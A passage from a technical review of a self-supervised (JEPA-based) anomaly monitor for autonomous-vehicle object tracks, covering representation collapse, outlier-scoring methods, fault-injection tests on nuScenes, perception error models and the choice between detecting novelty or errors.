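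θ̄ ← 0.99 θ̄ + 0.01 θ

Each update replaces 1% of the old average, so it takes 69 updates to replace half of it.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Context encoder | Transformer encoder with 10 attention heads and a depth of 5, then a three-layer output network; 450,000 parameters |
| Target encoder | Same structure; weights from the moving average |
| Predictor | Transformer decoder with 4 attention heads and a depth of 3; 51,000 parameters |
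| Embedding | 32 numbers per time step |
| Training | Adam optimiser, learning rate 0.00003, 250 passes through 18,253 tracks |
| Computation | 13.7 million operations per track |

Re-encoding the 27 road users present at an average moment in nuScenes twice a second would take about 740 million operations per second, a small load for a computer that can run a lidar detector.

At runtime, the monitor needs only the context encoder, which processes complete tracks. During training, that encoder received only tracks with four steps missing, while the target encoder received complete ones. This mismatch probably matters little because the two encoders' weights stay close together, but anyone rebuilding the monitor could easily test whether the target encoder works better.

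### Collapse

Training can reach zero loss through a useless solution called *collapse*, in which both encoders give every track the same 32 numbers and the predictor only has to output those numbers. A monitor with a collapsed encoder would give the running example the same score as a faultless track. An autoencoder can't reach zero loss this way because its targets are the recorded values, which training doesn't change. Collapse can also be partial, with embeddings that vary in only a few directions, so some kinds of fault don't change them.

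The stop-gradient and the moving average are meant to prevent this. Bardes and colleagues hypothesize why they might, adapting an argument from earlier work on images. Under the L1 loss, the best prediction is the median of all targets compatible with the context embedding. If the embedding encodes only that the object is moving, those targets differ widely and the error is large. Encoding the speed as well narrows the range of targets and reduces the error. So as long as the predictor is close to optimal, the context encoder can reduce the loss by keeping more information. The moving average is supposed to keep the predictor close to optimal by making the encoder change more slowly than the predictor.

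The target encoder still follows the context encoder, and 250 passes through the data are enough for both to collapse.

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, examined this with a simplified JEPA whose encoders are plain matrices. They asked whether an embedding close to zero grows or shrinks. In each direction, a drive γ makes it grow and a decay σ makes it shrink. The drive depends on how well the masked input agrees with the complete one, and the decay depends on the predictor's weights and the variance of the masked input. With μ = γ/σ, the growth rate λ satisfies

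λ² + (β + σ)λ + βσ(1 − μ) = 0

where β is the speed at which the target encoder follows the context encoder. If μ is above 1, the last term is negative and one solution for λ is positive, so the embedding grows. If μ is below 1, both solutions are negative and the embedding shrinks to nothing. The value of β cannot change the sign of the last term. For example, with σ = 1 and μ = 0.5, the slower decay rate is −0.29 for β = 1 and −0.05 for β = 0.1. The slower target encoder delays the collapse by a factor of six but doesn't prevent it.

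In this model, hiding less of the input and starting with small predictor weights both help. Multiplying those weights by α multiplies the drive by α and the decay by α², so μ is proportional to 1/α. More than 800 small JEPAs trained on tabular data behaved largely as predicted. However, the proof covers only linear networks, and Fertig and colleagues use Transformers.

Results from larger networks are mixed. *GURU* (2026), a paper on a system for automating engineering work, reports frequent collapse with a moving average alone, although its best-scoring model used one. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026) trained JEPAs with a moving average on brain recordings, and its automatic checks for collapse never triggered. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) found that the stop-gradient prevented collapse in small image classifiers.

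#### Checking for it

A low loss does not guarantee useful embeddings. In a comparison by De Melo Costa and colleagues, a standard JEPA for tables reached an average loss of 0.000 but a test accuracy of 28.2%. Its loss was low because its embeddings had become nearly uniform and therefore easy to predict. A version with a more stable predictor had a loss of 0.457 and an accuracy of 43.3%.

They recommend measuring the *effective rank* of the embeddings instead:

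effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The pᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of all embeddings, divided by their sum. They measure how much the embeddings extend in each direction. The effective rank is 32 if all 32 directions contribute equally, and 2 if two contribute equally and the other 30 contribute nothing. In the example above, it was 4.2 for the standard version and 12.5 for the more stable one.

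The encoder of Fertig and colleagues could have collapsed partially but not completely, because the monitor distinguishes faulty from normal tracks much better than chance. They don't report the effective rank of the 18,253 training embeddings, which would take little work to compute.

#### Other ways to prevent it

Engineers can also penalise collapse directly. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes two such penalties, VICReg and SIGReg. VICReg penalises dimensions that barely vary or that duplicate each other. SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction, and doesn't need a moving average. In *GURU*, the variant with SIGReg generally didn't collapse. *LeVJEPA* (2026) uses SIGReg as its only protection, on the grounds that the usual heuristics have no analytical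 guarantee. When De Melo Costa and colleagues added SIGReg to a JEPA for images, the effective rank rose from 107 to 186 and accuracy from 25.2% to 29.2%.

Penalties can also fail to prevent collapse. In *SADL* (2026), half of the training runs collapsed despite a penalty, because the penalty applied to the output of an extra network after the encoder. When a constraint was added on the encoder itself, no runs collapsed over ten random starts.

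Another option is to keep the target encoder fixed while the context encoder learns to predict its output. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) does this after training the target encoder by pixel reconstruction. The fixed targets rule out collapse by design, but on tracks they could bring back some of the noise that predicting embeddings is meant to avoid.

### Taking the maximum over time

The encoder outputs 32 numbers for each time step, but the scoring methods need the same number of inputs for every track. Fertig and colleagues therefore take the largest value over time in each of the 32 dimensions.

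The usual alternative to the maximum is the average, which dilutes brief errors. Suppose a dimension is 0.2 at every normal step and 1.0 at the single faulty step. The average is 0.30 for a track of eight samples and 0.22 for a track of forty, while the maximum is 1.0 for both.

However, the maximum only reflects increases. If the fault lowers the value from 0.2 to −1.0, the maximum stays at 0.2. With 32 dimensions, a fault will probably raise at least some of them, but the training doesn't ensure this, because the loss compares individual time steps and never uses the maximum. The maximum also doesn't show when an error occurred or whether it occurred once or ten times. Some information about the order of events remains, because the Transformer uses the whole track at every step.

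The maximum also depends on the length of the track. The largest of eight independent standard normal values is 1.42 on average, and the largest of forty is 2.16. Embedding values within a track aren't independent, so the effect will be smaller, but long tracks may still get systematically larger embeddings than short ones. A track of unusual length could then look like an anomaly. Fitting a separate scorer to each range of lengths would help, but each scorer would have less training data.

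### Three anomaly scores

The monitor stores or summarises the embeddings of the training tracks and measures how unusual each new embedding is compared with them. Fertig and colleagues tried three standard methods for this. This example uses two dimensions instead of 32. The training embeddings are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the new embeddings are at (0, 0), in the middle, and (4, 0), well outside.

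#### Local Outlier Factor

The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares how crowded the surroundings of a point are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, define it in three steps. The k-distance of a stored point o is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The *reachability distance* from a point p to o is

reach(p, o) = max( k-distance(o), d(p, o) )

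where d is the ordinary distance. Taking the larger of the two evens out random differences between points that are very close together. The local density of p is the inverse of the average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours:

density(p) = 1 / average of reach(p, o)

Finally,

LOF(p) = average of density(o) / density(p)

also taken over the k nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means that p is in surroundings as crowded as its neighbours', and a higher value means that p is more isolated.

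With k = 2, each corner of the square has its two nearest neighbours at a distance of 2, so its density is 1/2. The middle point is 1.41 from the corners, but its reachability distance is still 2, so its density is also 1/2 and its LOF is 1. The outer point is 3.16 from its two nearest corners, so its density is 0.316 and its LOF is 0.5 / 0.316 = 1.58.

The comparison with neighbours is useful when some kinds of normal traffic are much more uniform than others. Parked cars may form a tight cluster of embeddings and turning lorries a loose one. An embedding just outside the parked-car cluster can be suspicious even though it is closer to its neighbours than most lorries are to theirs. A single distance limit would either miss it or flag most of the lorries too.

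Fertig and colleagues use k = 15. In the Python library scikit-learn, LOF detects outliers within a single dataset by default. Scoring new tracks against stored ones requires turning on its "novelty" setting.

#### Angle-Based Outlier Detection

Someone in the middle of a crowd sees people in every direction, while someone far outside sees them all in roughly the same direction. Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek (2008), in *Angle-Based Outlier Detection in High-dimensional Data*, turned this into a score (ABOD), because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. For a point p and two stored points b and c, they compute

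w(b, c) = ⟨b − p, c − p⟩ / ( ‖b − p‖² ‖c − p‖² )

The numerator is the scalar product of the two difference vectors, so w is the cosine of the angle between them divided by the product of their lengths. The score is the variance of w over all pairs, and a *low* variance indicates an anomaly. The original definition also gives pairs of nearby points more weight in the variance, but the example omits this weighting.

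The four corners form six pairs. Seen from the middle, w is 0 for the four pairs of adjacent corners and −0.5 for the two pairs of opposite corners, so its variance is 0.056. Seen from the outer point, w is between 0.036 and 0.080 for all six pairs, and its variance is 0.00017, about 320 times smaller.

Distance contributes a lot to the score in this example, although Kriegel and colleagues describe it as a minor influence. The variance of the cosines alone would differ by a factor of only about 46. In general, doubling all distances without changing the angles divides each w by 4 and the variance by 16.

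#### Gaussian mixture

Here the Gaussian mixture fits its bell-shaped clouds to embeddings instead of raw tracks. The density at an embedding z is

p(z) = Σ πⱼ N(z; mⱼ, Cⱼ)

where πⱼ is the share of cloud j, mⱼ its centre and Cⱼ its covariance matrix. N is the normal density, and the anomaly score is −ln p(z). Fertig and colleagues again use five clouds.

The example needs only one Gaussian, centred at (0, 0) with a variance of 1 on each axis. The score is ln 2π = 1.84 at the centre and 1.84 + 4²/2 = 9.84 at the outer point, which is 4 units away.

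| New embedding | LOF (high = unusual) | Variance in ABOD (low = unusual) | −ln p (high = unusual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.056 | 1.84 |
| (4, 0) | 1.58 | 0.00017 | 9.84 |

All three methods rate the outer point as more unusual. But the mixture scores the corners at 2.84, so it rates the empty middle as more normal than any recorded track. If the embeddings of real tracks formed a ring, a faulty track in the middle could pass as normal. ABOD can have the same problem, since a point inside the ring has neighbours in all directions. LOF would be more likely to flag such a point if the ring were large and densely filled. On the JEPA embeddings, ABOD was slightly better than LOF at ranking faulty tracks, and clearly better than the mixture.

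### What the scores cost to compute

The mixture needs by far the least memory and computation. Once fitted, it is stored as about 2,800 numbers, whatever the size of the training set. LOF and ABOD need all 18,253 stored embeddings, or 584,000 numbers, which is still small for a car's computer. The estimates below count every addition and multiplication for 32-dimensional embeddings and assume a simple search through all stored tracks.

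| Step | Work for one new track | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | One pass through the encoder | 13.7 million |
| Gaussian mixture | Comparison with 5 clouds | about 10,000 |
| LOF | Distances to 18,253 stored tracks | about 1.8 million |
| Fast ABOD, 5 neighbours | The same distances, then 10 pairs | about 1.8 million |
| Exact ABOD | All pairs of stored tracks | about 11 billion |

Exact ABOD takes so much computation because it uses every pair of tracks, and 18,253 tracks form 18,253 × 18,252 / 2 ≈ 167 million pairs. Scoring a track this way would take nearly 800 times as many operations as encoding it. Scoring every training track against all the others, for example to find a suitable threshold, takes even more work, which grows with the cube of the number of tracks. Kriegel and colleagues needed more than eight hours to do this for 5,000 points on a 2008 workstation. The same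 computer would need over two weeks for 18,253.

They therefore also propose a fast version, which uses only pairs among the nearest neighbours. Fertig and colleagues name ABOD as their method but don't state the variant or the number of neighbours. PyOD, a public Python library of anomaly detectors, includes both variants. The code by Zhao, in *Angle-based Outlier Detector (ABOD)*, defaults to the fast version with five neighbours, which form only ten pairs. PyOD's *Tabular Detectors* lists the same default. The code also reverses the sign of the variance, so that higher scores mean more unusual tracks. Only the fast version is practical for a monitor that runs while the car drives.

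The fast version of ABOD selects neighbours by distance, so it loses some of the method's advantage in high dimensions. In a test by Kriegel and colleagues with 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, exact ABOD placed all ten outliers among its top eleven results, while the fast version found only two before its first mistake. They usually used a tenth of the data as neighbours. With 18,253 tracks, that would mean comparing about 1.7 million pairs of neighbours for each track, which is eight times the work of encoding it. They found no clear advantage for angles over distances in 25 dimensions, so the benefit for 32-dimensional embeddings is hard to predict. The variant and the number of neighbours can both change which tracks the monitor flags, so they are worth recording when rebuilding it.

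### Forecast errors and other recent approaches

The monitor of Fertig and colleagues uses prediction only for training and then scores the embedding, whereas many other label-free methods use the prediction error as the anomaly score. In the running example, a forecaster that has seen the first four samples would predict a speed of 10 m/s, so the reported 15 m/s would produce an error of 5 m/s. An engineer can read this error in ordinary units and see when it occurred, while taking the maximum over time hides the timing. But the error can also be large when a driver brakes suddenly for a child, and a wrong sample can spoil the next few forecasts.

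A JEPA can also produce an error score. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* points out that a video model that predicts later frames from earlier ones also measures how unexpected the later frames are. A track monitor could hide each time step in turn and compare the predicted embedding with the one from the complete track. This would locate the fault without new training, but an eight-sample track would need about eight times the computation.

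Forecasters can also account for other road users. The network of Lyu and colleagues models several vehicles together and passes its forecast errors to an isolation forest, so it can respond to unusual interactions, such as two cars on a collision course. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) uses three unsupervised models on video from a car's camera. One forecasts the paths of individual road users, another learns how pairs of them normally move relative to each other, and the third checks for unusual scenes. Having separate models also gives engineers a first indication of what kind of anomaly occurred.

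Two further methods move away from plain forecasting. *CroTad* (2025) combines contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish similar from dissimilar examples, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It marks the unusual points or sections of a trajectory and doesn't need a fixed threshold. That would help to locate a brief fault, although the paper focuses on changing routes rather than sensor errors. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers the intentions behind a vehicle's movements and looks for behaviour that doesn't fit them. It reports robustness to several types of noise and to anomaly types absent from training. For a perception monitor, robustness to noise can also be a drawback, because some of the noise may be the fault it should detect.

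## Testing on nuScenes with injected faults

To measure how many anomalies a monitor finds, engineers need recordings in which they already know which tracks are anomalous. Fertig and colleagues knew of none with labelled object states, so they injected faults by changing values in recorded tracks, then counted how many of the changed tracks the monitor flagged. The monitor is still label-free because only the test uses the labels. Injection lets engineers create as many faults as they want and know exactly which tracks contain them, but these faults may differ from the ones a tracker makes.

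### The protocol

The tracks came from FocalFormer3D, a lidar-based method, applied to the nuScenes recordings. Fertig and colleagues kept every track with at least eight samples, which left 18,253 for training and 3,841 for testing. They fitted the encoder and the three scoring methods to the training tracks. Then they made a copy of each test track and added an error ϑ to its speed at one time step:

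v[t] ← v[t] + ϑ, with ϑ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 5 m/s and standard deviation 0.1 m/s

About 95% of the errors are therefore between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s. In the running example, a fault of this kind makes the speed jump from 10 to 15 m/s for one sample. The final test set had 7,682 tracks, half of them altered.

Fertig and colleagues altered one feature at a time, partly to avoid detecting correlations between features. Altering only the speed has the opposite effect, because the speed no longer matches the unchanged positions and a monitor can use the mismatch.

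### How to read the scores

Every alarm threshold gives one true-positive rate and one false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both, and plotting one against the other for all thresholds gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. A few numbers summarise it:

- *AUROC* is the area under the curve. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.
- *FPR95* is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies.
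- *TPR1* and *TPR5* are the true-positive rates at thresholds that flag 1% and 5% of the normal tracks.

AUROC also has a more intuitive meaning, which follows from the formula in *Registration is a Powerful Rotation-Invariance Learner for 3D Anomaly Detection* (2025):

AUROC = (number of pairs in which the anomalous track scores higher) / (N₊ × N₋)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of anomalous and normal tracks. Suppose three normal tracks score 1, 2 and 4, and three altered tracks score 3, 5 and 6. The altered track scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

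AUROC gives every part of the ranking the same weight. A monitor for a fleet of cars will operate at a low false-alarm rate, so TPR1 and TPR5 are more relevant.

### Results

The table gives the results for speed errors of about 5 m/s. The values after ± are standard deviations over five training runs of the encoder.

| Input | Scoring method | AUROC | TPR1 | TPR5 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
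| Raw tracks | Local Outlier Factor | 0.521 | 1.0% | 5.1% | 93.9% |
| Raw tracks | Angle-based | 0.594 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 70.3% |
| Raw tracks | Gaussian mixture | 0.698 | 14.8% | 28.5% | 59.7% |
| Embeddings | Local Outlier Factor | 0.861 ± 0.03 | 27.1% ± 6 | 53.9% ± 8 | 62.6% ± 8 |
| Embeddings | Angle-based | 0.877 ± 0.04 | 23.4% ± 2 | 52.9% ± 7 | 52.8% ± 13 |
| Embeddings | Gaussian mixture | 0.791 ± 0.04 | 11.4% ± 1 | 38.8% ± 4 | 69% ± 14 |

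With angle-based scoring on the embeddings, a threshold that flags 1% of the normal tracks (38 of 3,841) catches about 900 of the 3,841 faults. A looser threshold that flags 192 normal tracks catches about 2,030. A threshold that catches 95% of the faults also flags more than half of the normal tracks, which makes the monitor useless in practice at that setting.

The encoder clearly improves detection, raising AUROC for all three scoring methods. On raw tracks, two of the methods do no better at the strict thresholds than flagging tracks at random. With embeddings, however, the Gaussian mixture catches fewer faults at 1% false positives than it does on raw tracks, and its FPR95 is also worse.

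Fertig and colleagues present angle-based scoring as their main method, and it has the best AUROC. But Local Outlier Factor is slightly ahead at 1% and 5% false positives, the range they consider important for a fleet. None of these gaps is larger than the variation between training runs, so the results don't show which method is better. With a spread of ±13 points on FPR95, someone who trains the encoder once could easily get 40% or 65%. That spread covers only randomness in training the encoder, and a different set of roads or faults would add more variation.

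### How much the test proves

The published detection rates cover only one feature and one fault size. Fertig and colleagues also plotted Local Outlier Factor scores for faults averaging 2.5, 5 and 7.5 m/s, and the scores rise with fault size, as expected. They give no detection rates for the 2.5 and 7.5 m/s faults, or for errors in position or heading. A fault of 5 m/s is also far larger than a good lidar detector's average velocity error.

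The even split between normal and altered tracks makes two further results look better than they would on the road. Angle-based scoring has an accuracy of 0.794 and an F1 score of 0.769. Together, these imply that its threshold flagged roughly 69% of the altered tracks and 10% of the normal ones. If only one track in 1,000 were faulty, fewer than 1% of the alarms at that threshold would be correct, and the F1 score would be about 0.014. Accuracy would be about 90%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would reach 99.9%. The true-positive and false-positive rates don't depend on how common faults are, so they are the right figures for estimating alarms per hour.

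Some of the false positives may be correct detections, because the "normal" half of the test set is unedited tracker output and will contain some real tracking errors. The protocol counts a false alarm whenever the monitor flags one of these errors. This matters most at the strictest setting, where the 38 highest-scoring normal tracks determine the threshold. If half of those were real errors, TPR1 would understate the monitor's performance.

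#### The missing baseline

The injected fault implies an acceleration of 10 m/s² followed by an equally violent deceleration, so a simple rule might find it. One candidate compares each speed with the average of its two neighbours:

D = v[t] − (v[t−1] + v[t+1]) / 2

In the running example, D is 15 − 10 = 5 m/s at the faulty sample. It is zero for a car that brakes steadily from 12 to 10 to 8 m/s. A real car could reach a D of 4 m/s only if its acceleration fell by 16 m/s² from one half-second to the next, for instance from speeding up at 8 m/s² to braking at 8 m/s². A limit of 4 m/s would therefore catch nearly every injected fault, except those at the first or last sample of a track, where one neighbouring sample is missing.

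How many normal tracks the rule would flag depends on how noisy FocalFormer3D's speed estimates are. If fewer than 1% of those tracks contain a natural spike of that size, the rule beats the encoder by a wide margin on this test, but if many do, the encoder may be the better choice. The dataset and the code of Fertig and colleagues are both public, so anyone can count these spikes with a few lines of code.

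Fertig and colleagues set out to test whether embeddings make anomalies easier to detect than raw tracks do, so they were right to run the same scoring methods on both. They also wanted to catch more than speed spikes. Whoever writes a rule for D already has spikes in mind, whereas the encoder learned only from ordinary tracks, without any information about the fault. Catching 23.4% of the faults at 1% false positives may also be enough for their purpose of collecting unusual cases for engineers to study later, because a fault that happens often enough will eventually be caught.

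But testing with a single type of fault cannot show that a monitor is more general than a simple rule. *Monitizer* (2024) is a tool for comparing neural-network monitors. Its tests on a digit classifier included noise, higher contrast, inverted colours and rotation, and different monitors did well on different anomalies.

### Harder faults to inject

A sudden jump is only one way for perception to go wrong. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) concentrates on three classes of error that are common in practice: random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. An engineer could extend the test with faults like these:

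| Fault | How to create it | Why it is harder to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent speed error | Raise the speed and move the later positions to match | Speed and positions agree |
| Drift | Move the object 0.2 m further sideways at each sample | Every single step looks ordinary, but the error reaches 1.4 m after seven steps |
| Constant offset | Move the whole track 2 m to the left | The shape of the track doesn't change |
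| Swapped identity | Exchange the remaining parts of two nearby tracks | The jump is small if the objects are close together |
| Ghost object | Insert an ordinary track where there is no object | The track itself is normal |
| Dropout | Delete one or more samples | The remaining samples are correct |

A monitor that examines one track at a time should do little better than guessing on constant offsets and on ghosts copied from normal tracks. Results for these faults are still worth including because they can reveal flaws in the test. An AUROC of 0.8 on copied ghosts, for example, would probably mean that the copying left some trace, such as coordinates far outside the range of the scene.

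The injected faults should include dropouts because they are dangerous. In the motorway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead vanished from the perception output for more than 0.4 s, and the following car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the returning car as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 s late. The nuScenes annotations have only two samples per second, so a gap of 0.4 s can fall entirely between two samples, and a realistic dropout test needs faster data.

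Every method, including the simple rules, should be tested on the same faults. A table with one row per fault would then show which faults justify the encoder's extra complexity. Drifts and consistent speed errors are good candidates, because a rule that checks for sudden jumps can't catch them.

### Perception error models

Even a varied list of faults doesn't tell an engineer how large the errors should be, how often they should occur or which of them tend to occur together. A *perception error model* estimates this from the mistakes of a real perception system. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write the idea as

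perceived world = true world + error

and fit the error term to data. Fertig and colleagues took their error model from this work, but kept only a small part of it.

Piazzoni and colleagues replayed the nuScenes sensor recordings through Apollo's perception software and compared its object list with the human annotations. They divided the area around the car into cells, using sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 m wide, and divided the objects in each cell into four groups by how much of the object is visible. For each combination of cell and visibility group, they estimated seven numbers. Five describe the errors in distance and angle as a bell-shaped distribution. The other two are the probability that a detected object stays detected at the next sample and the probability that a missed object reappears. For combinations with little data, they also used data from neighbouring cells.

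The last two numbers make the dropouts realistic. Suppose a detected object stays detected in the next sample with probability 0.95 and a missed one reappears with probability 0.30. In the long run, the system detects the object 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 86% of the time, and an average gap lasts 1 / 0.30 = 3.3 samples, or 1.7 s. If the software instead missed the object independently in 14% of samples, the detection rate would be the same, but an average gap would last only 0.6 s, which is much better for a planner.

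Piazzoni and colleagues then used their models in a driving simulator. The car came within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera-only model and in none with the lidar model. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model, but its position errors were so large that the car didn't recognise the coming collision. This is a reason to test monitors on position errors as well as speed errors.

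Their model treats each object separately and does not generate ghost detections. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to imitate the mistakes of three camera-based detectors on nuScenes, including false detections and errors that affect groups of objects. For example, a camera-based detector may report the same car twice at different distances along one line of sight.

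They compared the imitations with the real detectors by measuring the difference between their error curves, where zero means a perfect match. For the velocity errors of the detector DETR3D, a fixed bell curve that ignores the scene had a difference of 0.601. The best model that processed each object separately had 0.204, and EMPERROR had 0.133. The fixed bell curve is the closest of these to what Fertig and colleagues injected, which suggests that such faults can be quite unrealistic.

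Hanselmann and colleagues also searched their model for plausible errors that would mislead a simple planner. For one detector, this raised the share of scenes with a planned collision from 3.36% to 6.20%, although the errors were no larger overall than those of real detectors. A test that injects only large faults would miss errors like these. The model imitates a detector, so to use it for a track monitor, an engineer would still need to run a tracker on the detections it generates.

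### Finding the tracker's own mistakes

The most realistic faults are the ones the tracker has already made. nuScenes contains human annotations, so engineers can find these mistakes by comparing each track with the annotated objects. They use the annotations only to score the finished monitor, which remains label-free. The procedure could look like this:

1. Train the monitor and fix its threshold using unlabelled tracks only.
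2. At each annotated moment, match the tracker's entries to annotated objects of the same class.
3. Measure the errors in position, speed and heading for every matched entry.
4. Mark a track as a ghost if it has no match for most of its life, as a swap if it changes from one annotated object to another, and as a wrong state if an error exceeds a stated limit.
5. Count how many tracks of each type the monitor flagged, and how many correct ones.

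The matching can use the official nuScenes benchmark's method, which compares the centres of the boxes on the ground plane because lidar often returns too few points to determine an object's exact extent (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026). The benchmark applies distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and averages the results over all four (*The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning*, 2024). The standard validation set has 150 scenes, 6,019 annotated moments and roughly 122,000 annotated objects in range.

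The matching limit affects what counts as an error. Piazzoni and colleagues allowed matches up to 10 m apart, so they would count a car reported 5 m out of place as a large position error. With a 2 m limit, the same car would count as a missed object plus a ghost. Annotations in widely used datasets can also be wrong by up to 2.5 m, enough to make a correct track look like a ghost. It therefore makes sense to repeat the evaluation with several limits and inspect some of the apparent errors by hand.

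#### How many real errors there are

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports this matching for three perception systems on the nuScenes validation scenes, with a limit of 2 m. The table gives the counts for cars.

| System | Sensors | Missed-object tracks | Ghost tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | Lidar | 3,252 | 36,239 |
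| CenterPoint | Lidar | 3,554 | 40,172 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | 3,865 | 3,440 |

Real errors are plentiful. The ghost counts are so high partly because Kaul and colleagues kept detections with confidence as low as 0.1 and counted a ghost again whenever it returned under a new identity. One ghost car stayed more than 20 m ahead of the recording car for 19 s, almost an entire scene. Many others must have been brief, and the eight-sample minimum of Fertig and colleagues would remove those before they reached the monitor. This makes the data cleaner but excludes many of the tracker's mistakes from the test.

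#### A monitor tested on real errors

Scores tend to be disappointing when the errors are real rather than injected. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor that reads the internal activations of CenterPoint and predicts whether the detector has missed an object. They counted a frame as an error if at least one annotated road user in the corridor ahead (50 m forward and 5.5 m to either side) had no CenterPoint detection within 3 m. Of the 6,019 validation frames, 918 met this criterion.

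| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint's own confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to the nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM, using four successive frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

TRIM isn't label-free, because Yatbaz and colleagues trained it on frames with known errors. The distance method in the middle row is more like Fertig and colleagues' approach, although it too needs labels to select the error-free frames. Confidence did worse than guessing, probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects and so are more likely to include one that CenterPoint detects with high confidence.

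These figures aren't directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.877 for injected faults, because TRIM judges whole frames and looks for missing objects, which is harder than finding a speed spike in a track. But they show that a monitor can perform only modestly even when it learns from labelled errors, has access to the detector's internals and is tested on familiar roads.

### Novelty or error as the target

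Matching tracks to annotations also means that the test rewards detecting errors, whereas Fertig and colleagues' rule defines an anomaly as something the development data don't cover. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that errors are the right target, because a monitor is there to stop wrong outputs and detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a substitute for that.

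They define the *scope* of a model f as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

scope of f = { x : f(x) = true answer for x }

An ideal monitor accepts everything inside this set and rejects everything else. The scope differs from the familiar data, so a novelty detector raises a false alarm when the model is right about something unfamiliar and misses the error when the model is wrong about something familiar.

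Suppose a car records 10,000 familiar tracks, of which 1% are wrong, and 200 unfamiliar ones, of which half are wrong. Each group contains 100 errors. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 200 unfamiliar tracks and no others, so it would miss half of all the errors, and half of the tracks it flagged would be correct.

Guérin and colleagues measured the effect on image classifiers. They combined three standard image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar data each, including new classes, altered brightness and deliberate attacks, and tested two networks on every combination. A simulated perfect novelty detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the tests with new classes, and a larger share in the tests with altered images and attacks. They also compared six real monitors, whose ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or unfamiliar images.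 Outside-the-Box, for instance, caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar images.

They also object to novelty as a target because nobody can say exactly where it begins. One of their networks classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they brightened the images in three steps. Any of the three steps could be the point at which the images become unfamiliar, but it is much easier to decide whether an answer is wrong.

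Fault injection hides the difference between detecting novelty and detecting errors. In the test by Fertig and colleagues, every altered track is both unfamiliar and wrong, and every other track counts as familiar and correct, so a novelty detector and an error detector would get the same score. Telling them apart requires correct tracks of rare behaviour, such as a car that really is reversing on a motorway, and wrong tracks that look ordinary.

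The ordinary-looking errors probably make up a substantial share of all errors. Bogdoll and colleagues looked for failures by comparing two networks on the same lidar data. Bogdoll's dissertation *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the failures they found occurred "most often in seemingly normal situations".

#### Cleaning the training data

It also follows that a monitor meant to catch errors shouldn't be trained on examples that the model got wrong. One of the networks Guérin and colleagues used misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing misclassified images before fitting a monitor raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at 68%. The gain was small but consistent across the 54 tests.

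The equivalent for tracks would be to match the training tracks to annotations and remove the wrong tracks. That could help with errors the tracker makes regularly. The monitor would still need no examples of anomalies, but it would need human labels for training.

#### Later replies

Later work mostly evaluates monitors by whether they detect the model's errors, but it hasn't abandoned novelty detectors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) recommends test sets that mix ordinary data with new classes, altered inputs and attacks. The novel inputs help make the test difficult, but monitors are scored against the model's actual errors.

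*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin co-wrote, treats novelty as a separate thing to monitor. In its system for finding runways during landing, one monitor checks whether the aircraft is in the intended position, another checks whether the image has unusual properties such as extreme brightness, and a third looks for signs of an error inside the network. Each can catch something the others miss. Only 64% of the training images in the dataset came from the intended landing conditions, so an image can be covered by the training data and still fall outside the conditions the system was designed for.

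Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept novelty as a legitimate target but argue that common methods fail to measure it. A large distance between two embeddings shows only that the network represents the two inputs differently, and a network trained to tell cars from trucks need not represent a dog differently from either. In their experiments, keeping only the most useful dimensions of the embeddings improved one distance-based method by more than ten percentage points on average. But the dimensions that helped detect one kind of novelty made the method worse at detecting others, and choosing them required examples of the novelty to be detected.

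Li and colleagues mainly studied image classifiers trained on labels, so their result doesn't transfer directly to a self-supervised track encoder, though the difficulty of choosing dimensions probably does. Some of the encoder's 32 dimensions may respond strongly to speed spikes and others to drifts, and an engineer can't know which ones to trust without examples. This is another reason to test more than one kind of fault.

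#### Weighing errors by the harm they do

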